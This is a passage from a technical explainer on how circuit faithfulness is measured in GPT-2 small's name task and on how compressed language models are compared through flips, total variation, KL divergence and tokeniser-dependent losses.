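4. *Patch several components together.* If each makes a partial contribution, the group should flip answers that no single one could. A group that still has no effect on the output is a poor explanation of the behaviour.
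5. *Change the experiment.* Replace tokens instead of adding noise, corrupt a different token, and patch in the opposite direction. If the disagreement disappears, the original prompts or a backup component may have caused it.
6. *Test whether the model uses what was patched.* For a direction, remove the part that can't affect the output and also patch the whole component. For a lens reading, patch the layer at which the answer seems to arrive.

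## Judging whether a circuit reproduces the model

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they disable the rest of the model and compare what is left with the full model. *Faithfulness* is how closely the two match, for a given metric and method of disabling the rest.

Much of the debate about faithfulness concerns the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups with different functions. Its original faithfulness score was 87%, but small changes to the test can raise it well above 100%.

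### The share of the logit difference recovered

The 87% is a ratio of two logit differences, one from the circuit alone and one from the full model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}}} \times 100\%$$

If the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.5 logits and the circuit alone favours her by 3.05, the score is 87%.

A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out parts that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers. A score below 0% means that the circuit and the full model prefer different names. Usually the circuit is wrong, but when the full model gets a prompt wrong, a negative score means that the circuit gets it right.

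Other studies use the same word for a slightly different ratio. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, subtract the score on a corrupted prompt from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and the circuit's is 2.45. The first formula gives 70%, while the second gives 5.95 / 7, or 85%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, but how strict that threshold is depends on the formula used.

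### How the removal method changes the score

Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, because the rest of the network still needs an input in its place. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on another prompt (called resampling).

Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve what the prompts have in common, including that a name should come next, but remove the information about which name appears twice.

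*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept this circuit and the logit-difference metric but changed other parts of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut single connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with resampled ones instead of averages | Lower, but statistically significant only when removing whole components |
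| Treat all token positions alike instead of using the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that name the giver first ("John and Mary... John gave") instead of second | Higher |

The metric is the same in every row, so these differences come from the removal method and the prompts.

The first row casts the most doubt on the original result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by removing whole components. When Miller and colleagues cut the connections at those positions, which matches the description better, the median score was well over 100%. They argue that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

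There is no standard method for judging whether a circuit reproduces the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a different procedure.

Sometimes the replacement activations favor a particular answer. One of the seven studies examined how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with averages, accuracy was roughly 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. When they used activations from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations favored a wrong sport. In the second test, a circuit therefore has to overcome a bias toward a wrong answer, not just do better than guessing.

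The removal method can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this connection when removal means setting activations to zero, which destroys the position information, but not when it means resampling, which leaves that information intact. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they used resampling, while the reference circuit was based on setting activations to zero. With resampling used for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

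Miller and colleagues conclude that the removal method is part of the task's definition. In GPT-2 small, replacing activations with zeros tests for everything needed to produce the right name, including what makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only for what determines which name it outputs. Both are reasonable to study, but a score for one is not evidence about the other.

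### Averaging the scores

Even with the circuit, prompts and removal method fixed, there are two ways to average over prompts. Suppose a test has three prompts.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | −0.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 90% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% | +0.9 |
| Mean | 2.37 | 2.43 | 393% | +0.07 |

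The *ratio of means* divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, which gives 2.43 / 2.37, or 103%. The *mean of ratios* averages the three scores and gives 393%. The median score is 90%.

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit using the ratio of means. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher for the same circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

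Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme scores mostly reflect the metric. They studied *unfaithfulness*, the distance of a score from 1, on prompts that test whether a verb should be singular or plural. Extreme values remained even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the cause can't simply be that one circuit has to fit many prompts. These values usually occurred where the full model's preference barely differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

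One of their examples supports this well. On a single prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one. The metric was a difference between two probabilities, so the circuit and the model could differ by at most 2. For the ratio to reach 80, the model's preference must have changed by no more than 2 / 80, or 0.025, between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the high score is mostly a result of dividing by a very small number.

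They recommend the ratio of means, because it gives little weight to prompts on which the model has almost no preference. This is better than letting one prompt determine the result, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel. In the table above, the circuit falls short on two prompts and overshoots on the third, so it gets a nearly perfect score of 103% even though the average absolute gap is 0.53 logits. Reporting that gap as well would reveal the problem, and it requires no division by a small number.

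Even with this reply, the circuits may still be partly at fault. Wu and colleagues explain that when the model's preference is weak, the most important connections contribute much less while the minor ones contribute about as much as before, so the connections left out of the circuit make up a larger share of the total. If so, the circuit does explain less of the model's behavior on those prompts, even if the score exaggerates how much less.

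*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages the ratios, and its minimum gap of 0.5 prevents the worst outliers. But when the gap is just above 0.5, an error of half a logit still moves the score by nearly 100 points.

### Logit difference or KL divergence

Choosing a circuit by its logit difference can also exclude heads that are part of how the model works. Suppose some heads add 5.0 logits in favour of the right name and others subtract 1.5, so the full model's logit difference is 3.5. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a logit difference of 5.0, or 143% of the full model's, so a search for the highest score would leave out the harmful heads.

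Requiring a score close to 100%, instead of just a high one, removes that incentive, but a circuit could still score exactly 100% while omitting all the harmful heads and 1.5 logits' worth of the helpful ones.

KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing the circuit's probabilities with the full model's across the whole vocabulary. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing each connection in turn and discards it if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. The paper found KL divergence the simplest and most robust metric to optimise across its tasks, except for the Python documentation task, where it worked less well. On the name task, every head ACDC recovered belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

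But KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. In this invented example, both circuits leave the total probability of the two names at 0.52.

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "a" | Logit difference recovered | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.52 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 37% | **0.08** |

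Circuit 1 reproduces the choice between the names perfectly but swaps the probabilities of "the" and "a". Circuit 2 loses almost two-thirds of the logit difference between the names but gets everything else right. Circuit 2 scores much better on KL divergence, although it is the worse explanation of how the model chooses a name. It would be the better choice for someone who wanted to explain the model's whole prediction.

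Probabilities that round to zero are a problem here too. Wu and colleagues sometimes got an infinite KL divergence for this reason when they tested Pythia-160M, so they reported differences in logits or probabilities instead, but their KL experiments led to similar conclusions.

### How often the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often have several candidate circuits and keep the one with the best score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this picks the wrong one. They compared pairs of same-sized circuits, scoring each on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the full model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For one task, completing a year, they instead counted how often the circuit's answer was valid. A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with the lower KL divergence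 does worse on the second set of prompts.

The candidates came from four search methods: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Four of the tasks used ordinary trained models with circuits that earlier researchers had published, and the other ten used small models built to contain a known circuit. The table gives the results when Geng and colleagues resampled the removed activations.

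| Search method | Pairs misranked, published circuits | Average loss | Pairs misranked, known circuits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% | 0.3 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% | 0.1 points |

The loss is how much worse the preferred circuit did on the second set, averaged over the misranked pairs. The losses are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three replacements, so on most of the published-circuit tasks a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference in performance, so some of these misrankings are probably noise between two circuits that are about equally good.

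Changing the metric barely reduced ranking errors. On the published-circuit tasks, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the difference in probabilities 17.6% and the logit difference 16.4%. The logit-difference score counts a larger difference as better, regardless of the full model's value, so a circuit can score higher by omitting harmful heads. Agreement between the metrics is some evidence that a ranking is right, but all three preferred the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, which included tests with averages and zeros as replacements. In 144 of those 1,354 cases, the preferred circuit was worse by at least five points.

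The removal method mattered more than the metric. On the same tasks, KL divergence misranked 27.6% of pairs when removed activations were replaced with averages and 41.2% when they were replaced with zeros. Part of this rise is expected, because Geng and colleagues always measured the circuits' answers using resampled activations, and a circuit that does best with zeros may not do best with those.

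They attribute many of the misrankings to the replacements. Components inside a circuit still take input from those outside it, so replacing the outside activations also changes the circuit's inputs. To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's activations outside the circuits. KL divergence then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of the pairs, including on prompts they had not used to choose which activations to restore.

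This is good evidence that the replacements can affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they were the main cause. The researchers tried up to 50 combinations for each pair, and with that many attempts, one might reverse a close ranking for other reasons.

### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

A good explanation of a model should also account for its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested circuits for this on the name task. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The study measured how often four kinds of circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

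| Circuit | Replacement | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | Average | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | Resampled | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | Average | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Resampled | 88.7% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | Average | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Resampled | 90.5% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Average | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
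| | Resampled | 100.2% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Edge Pruning also learns which connections to keep. Faithfulness here is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers after subtracting the score of an empty circuit, so the 95.6% can't be compared directly with the original 87%.

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Nearly all these circuits reproduced fewer than half, because they tended to give the right answer where the model gave the wrong one. Edge Pruning's circuits had an almost perfect score of 100.2% with resampled activations but reproduced fewer than one in five errors.

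An overall agreement rate would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. For example, a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of prompts, but it would match the model on none of the prompts the model gets wrong.

Searching with KL divergence did not solve the problem. The ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits were all selected to match the model's full output, including on prompts it got wrong, but errors made up only about 1% of the prompts in the search. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

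One possible explanation is that the model's errors tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. On some multiple-choice science questions, this removed the gap. For one circuit in a Llama model, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers, 46.7% on those with narrow margins, and 54.9% on errors. On the name task, a gap remained for every circuit, so narrow margins explain only part of it.

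The hand-found circuit also lacked important parts. Zhang and colleagues searched for additional heads, each active only at particular token positions, and added 63 head-position pairs. On new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. With similar random additions, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

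Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the enlarged circuit again gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced. This fits an earlier result that most of GPT-2 small's failures on the name task involved "the keys". The original circuit describes how the model finds the right name but omits one cause of the model's errors.

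These errors also matter to the averaging dispute, because the ratio of means gives the least weight to prompts with a small logit difference, where the model's answer is most in doubt. The ratio of means is a sensible summary of the typical size of the effect, but a poor way to find out whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes.

Some circuits don't have this problem. On the Python documentation task, with averages as replacements, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Its faithfulness was 65.1%, while the hand-found circuit scored 101.7% but reproduced only 35.8% of the errors.

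### Testing components or connections

An automatic search usually selects individual connections, but many studies then test whole components. If a circuit includes one connection from an attention head, such a test keeps all of that head's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the search separately on rare words, common words and groups in between, then kept only the connections that every group's circuit shared. With only these shared connections, accuracy was 12% to 62%, depending on the model. With all outgoing connections restored, it was 51% to 99%. Restoring them raised accuracy by 22 points for the smallest model and 85 for the largest.

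This seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, who got higher scores when they cut individual connections. The metric is a likely reason, because cutting more connections can remove harmful ones, which can raise a logit difference without limit but can't raise accuracy above 100%. The two studies also used different tasks and circuits. Cutting individual connections is therefore not always a stricter test, but it is the right test for a circuit defined by its connections.

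Makou and colleagues also found that very different circuits can perform the same task. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on words of the same frequency. Even so, across the five models, a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's prompts as on the prompts used to find it. The connections that appeared for at least three of the five word groups recovered nearly all the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The searches had found different sets of connections within what seems to be the same mechanism.

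Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same task led to circuits with little overlap, and concluded that the model uses separate mechanisms. Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, given what Makou and colleagues found. A better test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. Wu and colleagues describe one such case, in which a circuit from one sentence made the model favour the wrong verb form in another, although the second sentence's own circuit favoured the right one. This shows a difference in function, but only for one pair of sentences.

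### What a faithfulness score supports

When Wang and colleagues originally tested the circuit, they replaced GPT-2 small's other attention heads with their averages over prompts with three different names, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's mean preference for the right name. This is strong evidence that the circuit's heads are responsible for much of the model's choice of name, but only on prompts like those in the test.

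Stronger claims need other tests. Showing that a circuit gives the same answers as the model requires comparing their answers prompt by prompt and counting the model's errors separately. Showing that the model depends on the circuit requires removing the circuit and keeping everything else. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found passed this second test easily, since removing them reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of 75 and to below 0.5% for the rest. Wang and colleagues also checked their circuit for completeness (whether it was missing anything the model uses) and minimality (whether it contained anything unnecessary), and reported that the results pointed to remaining gaps.

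Even if a circuit passes all of these tests, other circuits may pass them too. Repeating the search on new prompts shows which connections recur, and those are the safest to describe as part of the mechanism.

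## Comparing two models

Like a circuit, a compressed copy of a model can match the original's average score and still get different questions wrong. Developers usually compress a model by *quantisation*, which stores its weights in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so it needs less memory and runs faster. They then typically check that accuracy has barely changed.

Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. In the compressed copy, 60 of the right answers become wrong and 60 of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 120 answers, or 12%, have flipped.

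The number of flips also determines how precisely the test measures a change in accuracy. If a flip is equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the difference is √120 / 1,000, or 1.1 points, so the copy's true accuracy could be about 2 points higher or lower than the original's. With 6 flips in each direction, the standard error would be 0.35 points, and the unchanged accuracy would be much stronger evidence that compression did no harm.

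### Why flips nearly cancel out

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a way to judge compressed models. They applied six quantisation methods to Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and tested the quantised models on ten tasks. On seven of the tasks, accuracy generally stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Removing whole layers or individual weights also made flips rise steadily on MMLU, even where accuracy hardly changed.

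Surprisingly, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes nearly balance, even though on a four-option question any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer can move to another wrong option. They nearly balance because models tend to choose wrong answers by smaller probability margins, so those answers change more often. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method therefore changed 5.0% of the model's right answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones.

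On a test where the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, those rates would turn 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong answers to a different option. If a third of those 53 became right, the copy would gain 18 right answers, and its accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. If half did, it would gain 26, and its accuracy would fall by 0.4 points. Dutta and colleagues report that more than a third typically become right, because the right option is often ranked second.

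They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may not care about them. Counting them would have raised the totals by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. Someone who needs the copy to give exactly the same answers should count them.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because higher probabilities on some tokens offset lower ones on others. The changes can cancel out on text written by people, but not on text sampled from the original model, where the expected rise in loss per token is exactly the KL divergence from the original to the copy.

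To find out whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to 80 two-turn questions on a ten-point scale. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored 6.80 to 7.23. But one compressed copy of Llama 2 13B scored 0.35 points higher than its original, which they attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain much of the 70B model's decline, especially since all six comparisons share one baseline score. Dutta and colleagues also read the replies and found more mistakes in the compressed models' answers, though they acknowledge that their reading was subjective.

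### How many decisions a divergence changes

On MMLU, flips and KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98, but this doesn't show how many answers will change at a given KL divergence, or whether the same relationship between the two holds on other text.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) investigated this with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, on five sets of text. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where their top tokens differed. This count of *changed decisions* ignores whether either token is right, so it differs from a count of flips.

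The best predictor was *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v \in V} \left|P(v) - Q(v)\right|$$

The share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of top tokens change.

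The rule works only on average. If two tokens go from probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the decision changes with a total variation of just 0.02. If they go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, the decision stays the same, although the total variation is 0.30. In ordinary compression, such cases roughly balance.

KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of changed decisions because it grows with the square of small changes to the logits. Doubling those changes roughly doubles the number of changed decisions but quadruples the KL divergence. A method that cuts KL divergence to a quarter therefore only cuts the number of changed decisions by about half.

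The conversion also depends on the text, because the square root usually comes after KL divergence has been averaged over tokens. Here are two invented texts of 100 tokens each.

| Where the copy differs from the original | Average KL divergence | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every token | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 at ten tokens, 0 at the rest | 0.01 | 0.032 |

The two texts have the same average KL divergence, but the first should have about three times as many changed decisions. GSM8K solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the first. Across models and texts, the number of changed decisions per unit of square-root KL divergence varied by a factor of about four.

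This matters little when all the copies come from one model and the researcher uses one text. Among pairs of such copies whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked the two in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time. When both the model and the text could differ, the error rate was 10.8% for KL divergence and 1.3% for total variation. KL divergences from different companies' reports are therefore a poor basis for comparing their models.

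Felicio registered several predictions before testing eight of the models on code. The ratio of changed decisions to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, while three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half the models. In a later test on new models, one had a ratio of 0.91 on code, so total variation is a good but imperfect estimate of changed decisions. Anyone who can run both models on the task can count the changed decisions directly.

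### Whether the changes help or hurt

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split flips by direction. They call a question a *leapfrog* if only the copy gets it right and a *drop* if only the original does. With $\ell$ leapfrogs and $d$ drops on $N$ questions, the volume of disagreement is $\ell + d$, and $f$ is the share of it that consists of leapfrogs. Then

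$$\text{score}_{\text{copy}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{(\ell + d)(2f - 1)}{N}$$

This adds no information, since $(\ell + d)(2f - 1)$ equals $\ell - d$, but it separates how much changed from whether the change was good. In the opening example, the volume is 120 and $f$ is 0.5, so the score stays the same. With 40 leapfrogs and 80 drops, the volume is still 120, but $f$ is 1/3 and the score falls by 4 points.

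They tested 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model, on benchmarks that included programming, maths and following instructions. The table shows rank correlations with KL divergence, which they measured on Wikipedia text. The near-original copies are those with a KL divergence of at most 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral.

| Correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen, all copies | Qwen, near-original | Devstral, all copies | Devstral, near-original |
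|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Volume of disagreement | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Share of leapfrogs | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

KL divergence tracked the amount of disagreement throughout, but it was a good guide to the direction only when the comparison included badly damaged copies. There were some exceptions among near-original copies, where a higher KL divergence went with a smaller share of leapfrogs for Devstral on MMLU, and for Qwen on maths problems shown as images when it reasoned first. This pattern did not appear in programming, perhaps because many different programs can solve the same problem.

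The collapse among near-original copies is less clear-cut than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-offs partly so that the correlation with the score would not be significant. They got similar results when they instead kept every copy with at least 99% of the original's score. But copies that close may barely differ in quality, which leaves little for any measure to predict. Each group had 16 to 22 copies, so they could also have missed a moderate correlation. Their company, ByteShape, made at least one of the compressed models in the test, so it has an interest in how people rank them.

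Felicio gives an example that doesn't depend on a cut-off. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B gave the same KL divergence (0.10) on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed decisions. But one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

### Distance and capability

Dutta and colleagues call accuracy and perplexity *capability metrics*, and KL divergence and flips *distance metrics*. A distance metric uses the original model as the standard, so it penalizes a copy for correcting the original's mistakes. In the opening example, a copy that corrected all 300 wrong answers and changed nothing else would have a flip rate of 30%, far worse than the 12% for the copy that showed no improvement.

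Someone choosing a model for a new task needs a capability score on that task. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the task. Someone replacing a model inside a working system also needs to measure the new model's distance from the original, because other software, saved answers and earlier safety tests may depend on how the original behaved. For a model altered to forget a subject, this distance should be large on that subject and small elsewhere.

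*Speculative decoding* depends almost entirely on the distance between two models' predictions. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger model checks them together and keeps those that pass. This is faster than generating every token with the larger model, one by one. When the models sample their tokens, the chance that a proposed token is accepted is exactly 1 minus the total variation between their next-token distributions. For greedy decoding, Felicio predicted the acceptance rate from total variation with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and about 18% to 22% on code.

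To choose among many compressed copies of a model, Nikolić and colleagues recommend using KL divergence to discard damaged ones, then running benchmarks on the rest. This is sensible even if the benchmarks can't separate the remaining copies, since you can then choose by speed or memory use.

Any distance also needs a baseline. Fuadi and colleagues found that an identical model can produce different text on a different chip. Running the original twice under the same conditions as the copy shows how many changes occur without compression.

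### When the code gets KL divergence wrong

KL divergence can't be negative, but the machine-learning library PyTorch sometimes returns negative values for it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) traces this to rounding errors that also corrupt many of the positive values.

Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the copy gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The usual formula adds two terms:

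$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.501} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.499} = -0.000999 + 0.001001 = 0.000002$$

The two terms nearly cancel, so their sum is about 500 times smaller in magnitude than either one. Rounded to three significant figures, the terms are −0.000999 and 0.00100, which add up to half the true value. Common 16-bit arithmetic keeps only about three significant figures, and the sum over a real vocabulary has many thousands of terms.

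Yang and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic to measure the effect on two 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. PyTorch's standard function understated the average KL divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens, respectively. With its default setting, the function returned exactly 0 for both copies, because that setting divides by the vocabulary size as well as the number of tokens, and the result was too small for the 16-bit format to store.

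Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, can push the average too high because it leaves the positive errors in place. Correcting the function still left the values for more than 96% of tokens wrong by at least 1%, because the probabilities going into it had already lost precision.

The remedy is to start from the logits and add up terms that can't be negative. If $w_v = \log P(v) - \log Q(v)$, then

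$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v \in V} Q(v)\left[w_v e^{w_v} - \left(e^{w_v} - 1\right)\right]$$

This equals the usual formula because $Q(v)e^{w_v}$ is $P(v)$, and both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Every bracket is zero or positive, so large terms no longer cancel each other. When $w_v$ is small, the bracket is close to $w_v^2/2$, and calculating it from a series avoids the same cancellation inside the bracket.

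These errors should matter much less for a typical 4-bit copy, whose KL divergence from the original is often around 0.1. They matter for nearly lossless copies and for changes to a single component. Circuit searches such as ACDC rely on many very small KL divergences. On the name task in GPT-2 small, 19% of the connections' scores were negative or off by more than 10%, even in 32-bit arithmetic. The errors were in the smallest scores, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were unaffected. In GPT-2 medium with 16-bit arithmetic, only 38% of the top 1,000 were correct.

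### Models with different tokenisers

KL divergence and total variation compare probabilities token by token, so the two models must have the same vocabulary. Models from different developers usually split text differently, so even their losses are hard to compare.

Loss per token, like the per-token score of a long answer, depends on how finely a tokeniser splits the text. It also depends on vocabulary size. If an untrained model gives every token the same probability, its loss per token is the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, which is 5.5 for 256 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. Among such models, the one with the smallest vocabulary always has the lowest loss.

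Dividing by bytes instead of tokens fixes the first problem but not the second, as the untrained models' benchmark results showed. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that such models scored 3.24 bits per byte on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and 3.93 with about a million. Although the models are untrained, a tokeniser's vocabulary contains common strings from the text used to build it, so choosing tokens at random produces those strings more often than choosing bytes at random. With single bytes as tokens, the chance of writing "the" is 1 in 256³, or about 1 in 17 million. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens that includes "the", it is at least 1 in 1,000.

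Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all three of these properties:

- *Only the truth scores best.* For any given tokeniser, the true distribution of text gets a better expected score than any other prediction.
- *Same predictions, same score.* Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they split it.
- *Untrained models tie.* Models that have learned nothing get the same expected score under every tokeniser.

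The proof is short. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be untrained models with different tokenisers, and suppose they give different probabilities to some texts.

1. Imagine a world in which text follows exactly the distribution that $U_1$ predicts.
2. Build a model $C$ that uses the first tokeniser but gives every text the same probability as $U_2$. This is possible because the tokeniser loses no information.
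3. $U_1$ is the truth in this world, so by the first property it scores better than $C$.
4. $C$ and $U_2$ make the same predictions, so by the second property they get the same score.
5. $U_1$ therefore scores better than $U_2$, which contradicts the third property.

The proof allows $C$ to be any model, but a real network of limited size might not be able to copy $U_2$ exactly. The proof also relies on the strong condition that untrained models get equal scores on whatever text the evaluator uses. The practical lesson doesn't depend on these details, because each common metric lacks at least one of the properties.

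| Metric | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per byte | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unigram-normalised loss | Yes | No | Yes |

*Unigram-normalised loss* is the loss per token minus the loss of a simple model that predicts tokens only from how common each one is. The "yes" in its last column is based on treating that simple model as the untrained one.

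Whether a metric should score untrained models equally depends on the purpose of the comparison. For someone who will use the model and tokeniser together, a tokeniser's head start is a real advantage, and bits per byte rightly includes it. For someone studying how much the network itself learned, the head start distorts the comparison. It may also shrink during training, so the gaps between untrained models don't show how misleading a comparison of trained models would be.

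The choice of metric has affected at least one practical recommendation. In 2024 Tao and colleagues used unigram-normalised loss to work out the best vocabulary size for a model. They justified the metric by its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which on a fixed text is proportional to bits per byte. But their 56 results came from models of very different sizes, and larger models do better on both metrics. When Schaeffer and Koyejo controlled for model size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

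The best vocabulary size also depended on the metric. Unigram-normalised loss was lowest at 10,240 to 48,128 tokens, depending on model size. Bits per character was lowest at 96,256 tokens for every model size. That was the largest vocabulary tested, so the best size by this metric may be larger. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the values off a published chart, but small reading errors didn't change which vocabularies were best.

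### Similar perplexity, different strengths

Even when two models are nearly tied on a fair average, they may be good at predicting different things. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) developed *BehaviorBox*, a method for finding these differences without deciding in advance which kinds of text to examine. They compared models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The models used different tokenisers, so Tjuatja and Neubig multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each word to get the word's probability.

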